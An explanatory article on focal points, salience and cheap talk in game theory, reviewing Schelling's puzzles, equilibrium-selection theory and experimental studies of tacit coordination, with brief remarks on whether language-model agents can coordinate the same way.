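# Focal points and cheap talk in game theory, and whether they can be modelled in multi-agent AI

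## What are focal points and cheap talk?

Focal points and cheap talk are two ways people coordinate. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, people face a coordination problem when they do well only if their choices fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. A focal point is a solution that people choose without communicating, because it stands out to all of them. Cheap talk is communication that binds nobody and has no direct effect on the results. Economists developed both ideas to explain human behaviour, and AI researchers now study whether software can coordinate in the same ways.

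The idea of focal points comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. They hadn't been told where to meet and couldn't contact the other person, who faced the same problem. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When they also had to choose the time, nearly everyone chose noon. In a simpler game, two partners each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Of 42 people, 36 said heads.

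Schelling put a series of such puzzles to his respondents, most of them with about 40 answers:

| Task (partners win if their answers match) | Result |
|---|---|
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three; 7 came slightly ahead of 100 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner; 14 of the other 17 ticked another square on the same diagonal |
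| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000; all but 3 wrote a power of ten |
| Split $100 into pile A and pile B | 36 of 41 split it fifty-fifty |
| Choose a meeting place on a map | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

Schelling called the sample unscientific, and many of the respondents were his own students at Yale, in New Haven. He told Steelman (2005), in the interview *Thomas Schelling*, that most male students in 1950s New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, where all the trains from New Haven ran to Grand Central. When he asked students the question decades later, they almost never answered Grand Central. Controlled experiments have since confirmed that people match answers far more often than they would by chance, but the answer they choose depends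 on who they are.

### Four small games

In game theory, a game has players, options and payoffs. Each player chooses one option, and the payoffs are numbers representing what each player gets from every combination of choices. In the tables below, the players choose at the same time, without talking. The first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

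Heads-or-tails is a pure coordination game: players are paid only if they choose the same option, and every match pays the same.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players choose heads. If one player alone switched to tails, that player's payoff would drop from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call a set of choices, one per player, a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both choosing tails is a Nash equilibrium too, for the same reason. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players will reach when a game has several.

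In a Hi-Lo game one match pays both players more than the other.

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone would readily choose Hi. But both players choosing Lo is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one player switched to Hi, that player would get 0 instead of 1.

The battle of the sexes adds a conflict of interest. Each player prefers a different match, though either match is better than none. Schelling ran a version with heads and tails, in dollars:

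| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Of the 22 people in the first player's position, 16 chose heads. So did 15 of the 22 in the second player's position, although heads gave second players the smaller prize. If everyone had tried for the $3 prize, nobody would have won anything. Schelling concluded that the two sides together did substantially better than they would have at random. If every first player is paired with every second player, 58 per cent of the pairs match, compared with 50 per cent if both players toss coins. First players then earn $1.66 on average and second players $1.25. Random choice would also give each side $1.25 on average, so the whole gain went to the first players, whom heads favoured.

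A stag hunt sets a better equilibrium against a safer one. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs here come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which includes the game among its tests of language models.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

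Both combinations on the diagonal are Nash equilibria. Hunting stag yields more than hunting hare if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag yields 4*p* on average and hare yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stag is better only if *p* exceeds two-thirds. In a riskier version from the same set of tests, the two equilibria yield 5 and 3, and a hunter who chooses hare while the partner chooses stag gets 4. This raises the threshold to three-quarters. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

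### Labels, salience and focal points

A label is a name, position or appearance of an option that does not affect payoffs. "Heads" and "tails" in the first table are labels because swapping them, or replacing them with "left" and "right", would leave every number unchanged. Players can have labels too. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the example of a battle of the sexes between players called King and Duke, who might both expect the outcome that favours the King because kings outrank dukes. Standard game theory treats the game as the same whatever the labels, so it cannot use them to choose between equilibria.

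Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a player. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an equilibrium on which players' expectations converge because it stands out to all of them. It is harder for an option to be a focal point than to be salient to one player, but people clearly do use focal points. In Schelling's example, a couple lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, so neither can simply predict the other. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter might work, unless the store has several.

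Uniqueness can therefore matter more than prominence. On one of Schelling's maps, with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. People who are asked just to pick a number tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1, but when they have to match others the most common answer is 1, which is unique as the smallest positive whole number. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experimental study of coordination games, similarly distinguishes between two of the reasons players gave for their choices: picking the first thing that came to mind, and picking what would be obvious to people solving a coordination problem, such as the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris.

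Payoffs can also make an option stand out. Isoni and colleagues call an equilibrium a payoff-based focal point when players select it for a property such as equal payoffs or a high total payoff, and a label-based focal point when they select it by the names or descriptions of options or players. In Hi-Lo, the payoffs make Hi stand out. In pure coordination and the battle of the sexes, the payoffs of the two equilibria are symmetric, so only the labels distinguish them. In the stag hunt, different payoff-based cues favour different equilibria.

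The distinction matters most when interpreting experiments. When two people share a sum equally, they may do so because the equal split is focal, because they dislike inequality, or because they would feel guilty about taking more. When two people both choose heads, a preference for heads itself is a much less plausible explanation. Isoni and colleagues point out that most experimental tests of focal points vary the labels for this reason.

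Two of Schelling's puzzles help to show whether fairness explains why people choose equal splits. In one, two people each claim a share of $100 without talking, and they get their claims only if these add up to no more than $100; 36 of 40 people claimed $50. The other is the task with piles A and B, where each partner receives $100 if their piles match, whatever the sizes. The split doesn't affect how much either partner receives if the piles match, so fairness gives no reason to prefer an equal one, yet 36 of 41 people chose fifty-fifty. Equality evidently also works as a label that people can coordinate on. Fairness may still have been a motive in the first puzzle, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

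A tax problem shows that a small change in description can move a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a $25 tax. Each separately writes down how to share it, and if the shares fall short, each pays the full $25. This is essentially the puzzle of the claims with a smaller sum, but 7 of the 10 people with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher one chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split. The details didn't change the payoffs, but they gave the players more ways to divide the bill, and proportion to income no longer stood out.

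### How to measure agreement

If 36 of 42 people choose heads, how well have they coordinated? The share who chose the favourite, 86 per cent, overstates it, since a player who says heads may still meet one who says tails. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn players choose the same option. Many papers call it the coordination index. With *N* players, of whom *m*₁ choose the first option, *m*₂ the second, and so on, it is

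agreement rate = [*m*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *m*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

For heads-or-tails this gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722, or about 0.75. Choosing at random would give 0.5.

Chance agreement falls as the number of options grows, so a raw agreement rate of 0.5 is no better than chance with two options but far above it with sixteen. The normalised agreement rate corrects for this by multiplying the raw rate by the number of options. Random choice then gives 1 however many options there are, and heads-or-tails gives about 1.5. In the grid of sixteen squares, the 24 people who chose the upper left corner alone contribute 0.34 to the agreement rate. That is less than half the rate for heads-or-tails, but it makes the normalised rate at least 5.4. The normalised rate can never exceed the number of options, so heads-or-tails could not have scored above 2 even with perfect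 agreement. The measure is also meaningless for a task such as "write any positive number", where the options are unlimited.

### Cheap talk

A single message, "Grand Central, noon", would solve the New York problem. Such a message is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". It is costless, unlike a deposit on a restaurant table, which would also show the other person where to go. It is nonbinding because the sender remains free to go elsewhere, whereas a contract could impose a penalty for staying away. It is nonverifiable because the receiver can't check it, as they could with a live video from the station. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, calls such a message payoff-irrelevant, meaning that the same choices lead to the same payoffs whatever anyone said beforehand.

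Cheap talk can change what happens because listeners may act on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that does not. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, the firm learns nothing from her claim to high ability. Even when she has no reason to lie, there is a second equilibrium in which the firm ignores whatever she says and she gains nothing by telling the truth. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one.

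Sally's message is about a fact that only she knows. In the four games above, both players know all the payoffs, and the useful messages are about intentions, such as "I will choose heads." These messages work much like focal points, as another of Schelling's puzzles illustrates. Two players win prizes if they write down the same one of five letters. Their prizes differ, and neither knows the other's. One player proposes R, the best letter for that player, and the referee then forbids further communication. Five of the eight proposers wrote R, as did eight of the nine receivers. The proposal wasn't binding, and the receivers had no reason to think R was good for them, but no other letter stood out to both players.

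### Two open questions

A model of salience would have to predict which option players will choose in a new game, given its labels and some description of the players. Schelling doubted that reasoning alone could do this. He compared the skill involved to puns and anagrams, and thought that this part of game theory would always depend on evidence about what people do. He was just as firm that paying attention to labels is rational, because players who ignore a detail that could help them both are playing badly.

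The other question is whether artificial agents can use salience. These agents may be programs with hand-written rules, systems that learn by trial and error, or language models, which learn from large amounts of text. Designers have tried hand-written rules for some time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2000 onwards that used focal points to let agents coordinate without explicit communication. A designer who writes such a rule needs at least a rough model of salience. A language model might not need one if it can learn enough about what people find obvious from human writing. The result would still depend on whose writing it learned from. An agent that learned about New York from Yale students of the 1950s would wait at Grand Central, while Schelling's later students would probably go somewhere else.

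## Why can standard game theory not single out a focal point?

Ignoring labels lets game theorists analyse many situations at once. Two friends choosing between cafés and two engineers choosing between screw threads are playing the same game if the payoffs are the same. But without labels, nothing distinguishes one way of coordinating from another in a pure coordination game.

### Choosing without labels

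Suppose two players each choose one of *n* options and win a prize only if they choose the same one. If their choices cannot depend on how the options are labelled, and both players must get the same advice, a theorist can only advise them to choose at random with equal probabilities.

The proof is short. Let the advice be to choose option 1 with probability *p*₁, option 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on. Now swap the names of options 1 and 2. The table of payoffs looks exactly as it did before, so the advice must stay the same too, which is possible only if *p*₁ = *p*₂. The same swap works for every other pair. All the probabilities are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/*n*. Both players choose option 1 with probability 1/*n* × 1/*n*, and the same goes for each of the *n* options, so

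probability of a match = *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*.

If two players each choose from ten options with equal probability, they match one time in ten. Neither can do better alone, because the other is equally likely to choose any option. Randomising equally over all ten is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The game has 1,023 Nash equilibria, one for every group of options that both players might choose from with equal probability. Players who both randomised over the same three options, for example, would match one time in three. The ban on labels rules out every equilibrium except randomising over all ten, which has the lowest success rate.

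*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that choosing among *n* options with equal probability guarantees a success rate of 1/*n* whatever the partner does, and that no other strategy guarantees more. This guarantee is useful against an opponent, but less so with a partner who is also trying to match.

The same paper points out that, without labels, heads-or-tails is the same game as one in which the players win by choosing different sides, because renaming one player's options turns either game into the other. Real players find the two games very different, because they have no obvious way to settle who takes heads when they have to choose different sides.

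*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) derives equal randomisation by imagining that each player consults a game theorist. Two players must choose the same one of four identical objects to win $12 each. One player's game theorist might call the objects A, B, C and D, but the other's might assign the letters differently, so the advice "choose A" would be useless. The paper requires the advice to be a Nash equilibrium and to treat indistinguishable options, and indistinguishable players, equally. Only choosing each object with probability one quarter meets these conditions. With four players instead of two, all of them would match only one time in 64.

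A small change to the objects can create a difference that the consultants can use in their advice. In the table, they give the advice with the highest payoff for both players among all advice that meets the conditions.

| The four objects | Advice | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | Mix over all four | 1/4 |
| One pays $5, the others $12 | Choose the $5 object | 1 |
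| One has a different shape | Choose the odd one out | 1 |
| Two of each shape, with no agreed ranking of shapes | Mix over all four | 1/4 |
| Two of each shape, and everyone ranks the same shape first | Mix over the two of that shape | 1/2 |

The $5 object is the worst on the table, but it is the only one that both players can identify. Choosing it earns each of them $5 for certain, whereas mixing over the other three earns $4 on average. A label lets the players identify the odd shape in the same way, even if they have never seen either shape before. The case with two objects of each shape is harder because the players need a shared ranking of shapes. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics assume that one exists, without trying to say what it would be. Allowing labels therefore removes the obstacle in the proof, but a theorist still has to explain which labels people find salient.

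### The case for ignoring labels

Game theorists have defended the standard theory, even though it does no better than chance, mainly because they wanted to predict what perfectly rational players would do. Such a prediction must still hold when the players know it. The mathematician John Nash argued that if a rational prediction is unique and the players know it, it must be an equilibrium, since otherwise some player would depart from it. Van Damme notes in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) that this argument needs a single prediction for every game, although many games have several equilibria.

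Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposes a procedure for selecting one equilibrium in any game. Van Damme traces their theory to three postulates: the solution must be unique, players who know it must have no reason to depart from it, and the theory must apply to every game regardless of context. Harsanyi and Selten call the last requirement endogenous expectations, meaning that what players expect of each other must follow from the mathematical structure of the game alone. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution. On this view, ideally rational players of heads-or-tails must toss a coin, because the structure of the game gives them no reason to favour either side.

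Ignoring context means ignoring earlier moves as well as labels. Suppose that before a battle of the sexes with prizes of $3 and $2, the first player could have taken $2.50 and left, but chose to play. The second player might well conclude that the first is aiming for the $3 prize. Van Damme uses an example of this kind to show that Harsanyi and Selten's postulates rule out that conclusion. Under these postulates, the second player must treat the game as if it had just begun and regard the first player's decision to enter as a mistake. Van Damme considers both this view and the rival view, that context matters, to be coherent.

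The battle of the sexes also shows how symmetry leaves both players worse off. If the players must have symmetric roles, each chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then match 48 per cent of the time and earn $1.20 each on average. Schelling's respondents leaned towards heads and did better than that in both positions, even though heads favoured only the first players.

Schelling thought that a theory of how people should play must do at least as well as people do without it. He also thought that most situations, and perhaps all of them for practised players, offer some clue that lets players' expectations converge. If he is right, the relabelling proof is sound but describes a situation that real players seldom face.

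In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden reads Schelling as having a pragmatic view of rationality. The advice to choose what is salient benefits each individual who follows it, given what other people tend to do. The benefit grows as more people follow the advice, so it still works when everyone has heard it. Everyone also does better if all follow it than if nobody does. On this view, players need no further proof that a clue is rational to use.

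The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite position, using an example set in 1910. Two people have arranged to meet off the 12.05 from Leicester to London, then realise that two trains arrive at that time, one at St Pancras and one at Marylebone. Both know that the St Pancras line carries more passengers, which makes it salient, but neither cares which station they meet at. Gauthier held that rational players who maximise their payoffs cannot use the passenger numbers directly, because these don't affect the payoffs. He thought they could still reach St Pancras by redescribing their options as "seek what is salient" and "ignore it". Sugden objects that Gauthier never justifies the ban on using the passenger numbers directly.

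### Selecting by payoffs

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives a way to choose between equilibria when their payoffs differ. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as high a payoff and some player a higher one, as hunting stag together does in the stag hunt.

Risk dominance takes into account what players lose if their partner does something else. In a game with two players and two matches, A and B, suppose a player thinks the partner will choose A with probability *p*. The threshold is the value of *p* above which A is the better choice:

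threshold for A = loss from leaving match B alone / (loss from leaving match A alone + loss from leaving match B alone).

A risk-dominates B if the two players' thresholds for A add up to less than 1, and the reverse holds if they add up to more than 1. In the stag hunt, a player loses 4 − 3 = 1 by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 − 0 = 2 by switching to stag while the other hunts hare. Each player's threshold for stag is therefore 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The two thresholds add up to 4/3, so hare risk-dominates stag.

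| Game | Sum of thresholds | Payoff-dominant match | Risk-dominant match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo (2 or 1) | 2/3 for Hi | Hi | Hi |
| Stag hunt | 4/3 for stag | Stag | Hare |
| Battle of the sexes ($3 and $2) | 1 for heads | Neither | Neither |
| Heads-or-tails | 1 for heads | Neither | Neither |

In the stag hunt, where the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players can rely on each other to pursue what is best for both. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments fully convincing, and such trust may not be justified. In heads-or-tails, both criteria produce a tie. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure replaces tied candidates with a new one derived from their average, which in this game is the coin toss again.

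### The Hi-Lo puzzle

Both criteria favour Hi in Hi-Lo, but a criterion for ranking equilibria does not yet give an individual player a reason to play Hi. David Hodgson pointed out this difficulty in 1967, and Sugden illustrates it with two footballers. Player A can pass left or right, and B must run left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise.

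Their coach tells A and B beforehand that they should both go right. For A, going right is better only if B goes right too, and B has no more reason from the coach to do so than A has. A should go right if the probability that B goes right is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent. To estimate that probability, A has to consider what B expects A to do, which depends on what A expects B to do. Each step depends on another assumption about what the other player expects, so A never reaches the unconditional conclusion "go right". The same reasoning would support going left if each expected the other to go left.

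Selfishness does not cause this problem, since the payoffs are the same if each footballer cares only about the team. A could escape the circular reasoning by assuming that B is equally likely to go either way, which would make right the better choice, but A would then be treating a rational partner as if they chose at random.

Gauthier proposed adding a principle of rationality under which each player should do their part in an equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others. The principle is consistent with standard game theory, since it always selects a Nash equilibrium. Sugden objects that it tells the players what to do jointly, while A asked what A should do individually. A can rely on the principle only if B will follow it, and individual rationality does not establish that B will. Some theorists conclude that players must ask "What should *we* do?", an approach known as team reasoning.

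### Does salience give a reason to act?

The same gap appears when a label makes one option stand out. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, asks what perfectly rational players could infer from salience alone. In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a board of red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. Just before they choose, both hear a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, clothes and food will all be red. Red now stands out to both, and each knows it stands out to the other.

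Sally reasons that she should press red if Joe does. Joe knows that red stands out, but he too knows only that he should press red if Sally does. When Sally tries to work out what Joe will do, she finds that he faces the same question about her. Gilbert concludes that salience gives neither of them a reason to press red. They would have one if they knew that people tend to choose what is salient, but Gilbert excludes this knowledge because she wants to know whether reason alone could produce the tendency.

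The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that players do have a reason to choose the salient option, since it is the only way, or the easiest and most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work just as well if both players did it. Calling red more reliable assumes that people are more likely to choose it, which is the point in question. She makes the same objection to Gauthier's redescribed options, since Sally has a reason to redescribe the problem only if Joe will too.

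In a variant of the story, the radio reports that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red still stands out, but now as the colour that neither will press. A conspicuous option is therefore not always the one to choose, because the choice depends on what its conspicuousness leads each player to expect of the other.

The philosopher David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969) centres on expectations. As Gilbert reports it, each player supposes that the others tend to choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose anything else. That belief gives the player a good reason to choose it too. Nobody needs to have the tendency, as long as everyone believes the others do. Gilbert finds this disturbing, because all the players could be acting on reasons while wrongly believing that the others act on impulse. She thinks it more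 plausible that people feel a pull towards the salient option themselves, assume others feel it too, and see no reason to resist.

The belief can be very weak. If Sally thinks that Joe will press red with probability 28 per cent and each other colour with probability 24 per cent, red is her best choice. If Joe thinks the same about her, both press red and go free. So a slight tendency in human behaviour can produce perfect coordination if each player knows about it. This also narrows the disagreement with Schelling, who based his advice on evidence of how people choose. Gilbert's argument shows that players need such evidence, or at least some belief about each other that does not follow from rationality alone.

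### A shared coin toss

Game theorists can model players who act on a common cue by using correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced. Players may receive related signals before they choose, and each follows a rule that turns signals into choices. The rules form an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their rule while the others keep theirs.

In the battle of the sexes with prizes of $3 and $2, two players can coordinate by watching the same coin toss and both choosing the side that lands up. A player who chooses the other side gets nothing, so neither has a reason to deviate. They always match, and each earns $2.50 on average, more than twice the $1.20 they would earn by randomising separately. This is also fair, since each player gets their favourite outcome half the time.

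But the players could do equally well by choosing the opposite of what the coin shows. Always choosing heads, whatever the coin shows, is also an equilibrium. Following the coin seems obvious largely because its sides have the same names as the options. If one side were red and the other blue, "red means heads" and "red means tails" would be equally good rules. Players who had not agreed on a rule beforehand would win only if they picked the same one, so they would face a pure coordination game with two options. Without labels, they would again succeed half the time. Correlated equilibrium describes what players can achieve once they share a cue and a way of reading it, but it doesn't explain why they attend to that cue or read it in the same way.

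## How well do people coordinate without talking?

Players who know only that their partner is rational can coordinate no better than chance. Real players also share habits and knowledge, which help a great deal when the players don't care which option they both choose, but much less when each prefers a different one.

### Matching when payoffs are equal

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea in a controlled experiment. Some people answered questions such as "choose a date" in any way they liked, while others tried to give the same answer as a partner. If people agreed only because the same answers came to mind, trying to match would not make them agree more often. Later researchers adopted two terms from this comparison. Primary salience is the tendency to pick an option when nothing depends on the choice, and secondary salience is the tendency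 to choose what one thinks others would pick.

How often people match depends on the question. In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) asked 100 students at the University of East Anglia in Norwich to match a partner's answers in 16 categories. In half the categories the students could write any answer, and in the other half they chose from the five most popular answers in a pilot study. The table shows agreement rates for seven categories and the average for all 16.

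| Category | Agreement, any answer | Agreement, five options | Favourite answer (any / five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.85 | 0.65 | Football / football |
| Fast-food chains | 0.71 | 0.61 | McDonald's / McDonald's |
| Cities | 0.42 | 0.46 | London / Norwich |
| Car makers | 0.42 | 0.33 | Ford / Ferrari |
| Colours | 0.34 | 0.25 | Blue / red |
| Metals | 0.24 | 0.57 | Iron / gold |
| Positive numbers | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1 / 10 |
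| Average of all 16 | 0.45 | 0.41 | |

Random choice among five options would give 0.20, so the students did about twice as well as chance. Agreement was significantly higher with a short list in only one category, metals, and significantly higher without one in six categories, though four of those six results meet only a lenient statistical standard. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had expected a short list to make matching easier.

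To find out why, the researchers asked other people to apply seven rules to the same categories, such as choosing a favourite, the best-known item or the odd one out. When everyone applied the same rule, a list of five led to more agreement, as expected. But people trying to match seem to use different rules depending on whether they have a list, which accounts for part of the result. For example, most students chose London when asked an open question about cities, but Norwich was the most common choice when it appeared on a list.

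### When the odd one out loses its pull

People can also overlook a rule that would have worked. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students at the University of California, San Diego, $5 for choosing the same card as a partner from a set of three. Each set contained two American presidents and one Chinese city. The students shuffled their cards first so that they couldn't coordinate on the first or last one. A second group picked a card freely, and a third earned $5 if both partners found the card that differed from the other two.

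| Cards | Chose the city when picking freely | When trying to match | When looking for the different one | Normalised agreement rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce, Buchanan, Tianjin | 48% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Pierce, Buchanan, Shanghai | 71% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |

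The city is the odd one out in every row, and students who looked for the odd one out nearly always found it. When the choices were two obscure presidents and a less famous city, most students who were trying to match also chose the city. When the choices were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, 33 per cent of pairs matched, which is no better than chance. About 87 per cent would have matched if all the students had looked for the odd one out.

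The same happened with photographs of one man and three women. When none was famous, 57 per cent of players chose the man. The share fell to 35 per cent when all four were celebrities, and to 25 per cent when only the women were. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that prominent options lead people to guess what others will think of first, even when several options are equally likely to come to mind. The effect is not universal. In an earlier experiment, 44 per cent of Dutch students chose Mannheim from a list that also included four capital cities.

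### A small conflict of interest

In the games so far, players did not care which match they reached. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) gave some players a reason to care by making the payoffs unequal. According to the instructions in the paper's web appendix, each player chose X or Y. In the equal version, both players received $5 if they made the same choice. In one unequal version, matching on X gave the first player $5 and the second $6, and matching on Y gave the first player $6 and the second $5. In other versions, the larger prize was $5.10 or $10.

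| Prizes for a match | Players choosing X | Expected coordination |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

The agreement rate is also called expected coordination. A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make people agree less often than if they had tossed coins.

Players in the unequal games failed in two opposite ways. With $5 and $6, most players on both sides went for the larger prize. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, report that only 33 per cent of first players chose X, compared with 61 per cent of second players, whom X favoured. A first and a second player therefore matched with probability

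0.33 × 0.61 + 0.67 × 0.39 = 0.46.

When the payoffs were $5 and $5.10, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did. Both sides tended to choose the option that paid their partner more. A player might do this because they expect their partner to go for the extra ten cents and want to match that choice. If both players reason this way, they choose different options and fail to coordinate.

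Both patterns lower the chance of a match for the same reason. If a share *x* of players on each side choose their own favourite, a match requires one player to insist and the other to give way, so

probability of a match = 2*x*(1 − *x*).

If the same share *x* of each side gives way, players coordinate at most half the time, and less often as *x* moves away from one half. A coordination rate of 38 per cent corresponds to about three-quarters of each side giving way. Players can coordinate more than half the time only if both sides lean towards the same option, as Schelling's 44 respondents did when most of them chose heads regardless of whom it favoured.

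### Raising the stakes

Parravano and Poulsen tested whether players pay more attention to labels when more money depends on matching. They gave 288 students in Norwich a single choice between slips of paper marked A and B, expecting A to stand out because it comes first in the alphabet. In some pairs, both players received the same amount for matching, either 50p, £5 or £15 each. In others, one player received 20 per cent more than the other, and which player received more depended on whether they matched on A or B.

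| Stakes | Coordination, equal payoffs | Coordination, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 50p (or 50p and 60p) | 75% | 50% |
| £5 (or £5 and £6) | 72% | 50% |
| £15 (or £15 and £18) | 96% | 50% |

At £15 with equal payoffs, 47 of 48 students chose A, so higher stakes can make people use a label more reliably. They did not help when the payoffs were unequal and the players wanted different matches. Students in both roles then split almost evenly between A and B, and neither pattern from the American experiment clearly reappeared. The study had only 24 students in each role, so it could have missed a moderate tendency.

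### Making one player stand out

When players' interests conflict, labels attached to players may help them coordinate better than labels attached to options. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which two players could share 800 points, with 600 for one and 200 for the other. In the plain battle of the sexes, the players reached the split that favoured the first player 19 per cent of the time. This is almost exactly the 3/16 that standard theory predicts for players who randomise, because the first player insists with probability 3/4 and the second gives way with probability 1/4.

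Cooper and colleagues then had one player choose first, without telling the second player what the first had chosen. The players now reached the first player's favourite match 62 per cent of the time. They did so 63 per cent of the time when the first player could instead leave the game with 100 points for each player, which was less than either player would get from a match. Neither change gave a player who ignores labels a new reason to prefer either choice, but both made the first player more conspicuous than the second.

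Other experiments have used gender as a label. In a Swedish experiment by Holm, both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often when they faced a woman. This helps a man and a woman coordinate on the outcome the man prefers, but makes two women more likely to clash. This result is less clear evidence of focal points than the experiment with an unseen first move, because players may also have acted on their attitudes towards women.

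### Dividing discs on a table

Labels on options can also retain some of their effect when they suggest who should get what. Isoni and colleagues review several experiments with a game called the bargaining table. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each player and two or more discs, each worth a sum of money. Without talking, each player claims one or more discs. Both keep what they claimed unless they claimed the same disc, in which case neither gets anything.

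With two discs worth £6 and £5, this is a battle of the sexes in which each player would like the more valuable disc. Placing one disc near each base doesn't change the payoffs, but it suggests a rule that each player takes the nearer disc. In such games, 76 per cent of players on the left and 78 per cent on the right claimed the nearer disc. The table shows the average share of the available money that players would earn in these games and in games where neither disc was clearly closer to one player.

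| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | No clear nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness still helped players coordinate when the discs were worth 6 and 5, a much larger gap than the one that made the letter X ineffective. It helped a little at 8 and 3, but made no significant difference at 10 and 1. One likely reason nearness works better than a letter is that people already use it to settle who owns what, so players have a familiar idea of who should take which disc.

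The effect also appeared in more complicated layouts with four or eight discs. When discs lay in clusters, players could treat each cluster as a unit and give it to the nearer player, and they agreed more often than in layouts without such cues. Sitzia and Zheng had pairs of people make each decision together, and these pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly.

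Players who knew only their own values for the discs claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew they were in a battle of the sexes. One might have expected the opposite, because players who couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted might worry less about conflict and rely more on nearness.

Players may also have to weigh a cue against an equal split. In an earlier card game, two players could share £10 if they held four aces between them. When each held two aces, 95 per cent claimed £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, the uneven split of aces changed many claims, but about half of the players on each side still claimed £5. Only 12 per cent of players with three aces claimed £7.50, the share that matched their contribution, while 24 per cent claimed £6.

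Schelling thought such cues would work much the same way when people could bargain openly. To test this, researchers gave players 90 seconds to change their claims on the bargaining table while watching each other's. The players rarely left money unclaimed, and they preferred the most equal of the divisions that used all of it. Nearness mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good by both standards, and then it influenced who got the larger share.

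### Conflict or inequality?

In the battle of the sexes, unlike in pure coordination games, the players disagree about which match is better, and one ends up with less than the other. Either difference might explain why labels work less well there. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) presents a game designed to separate the two explanations.

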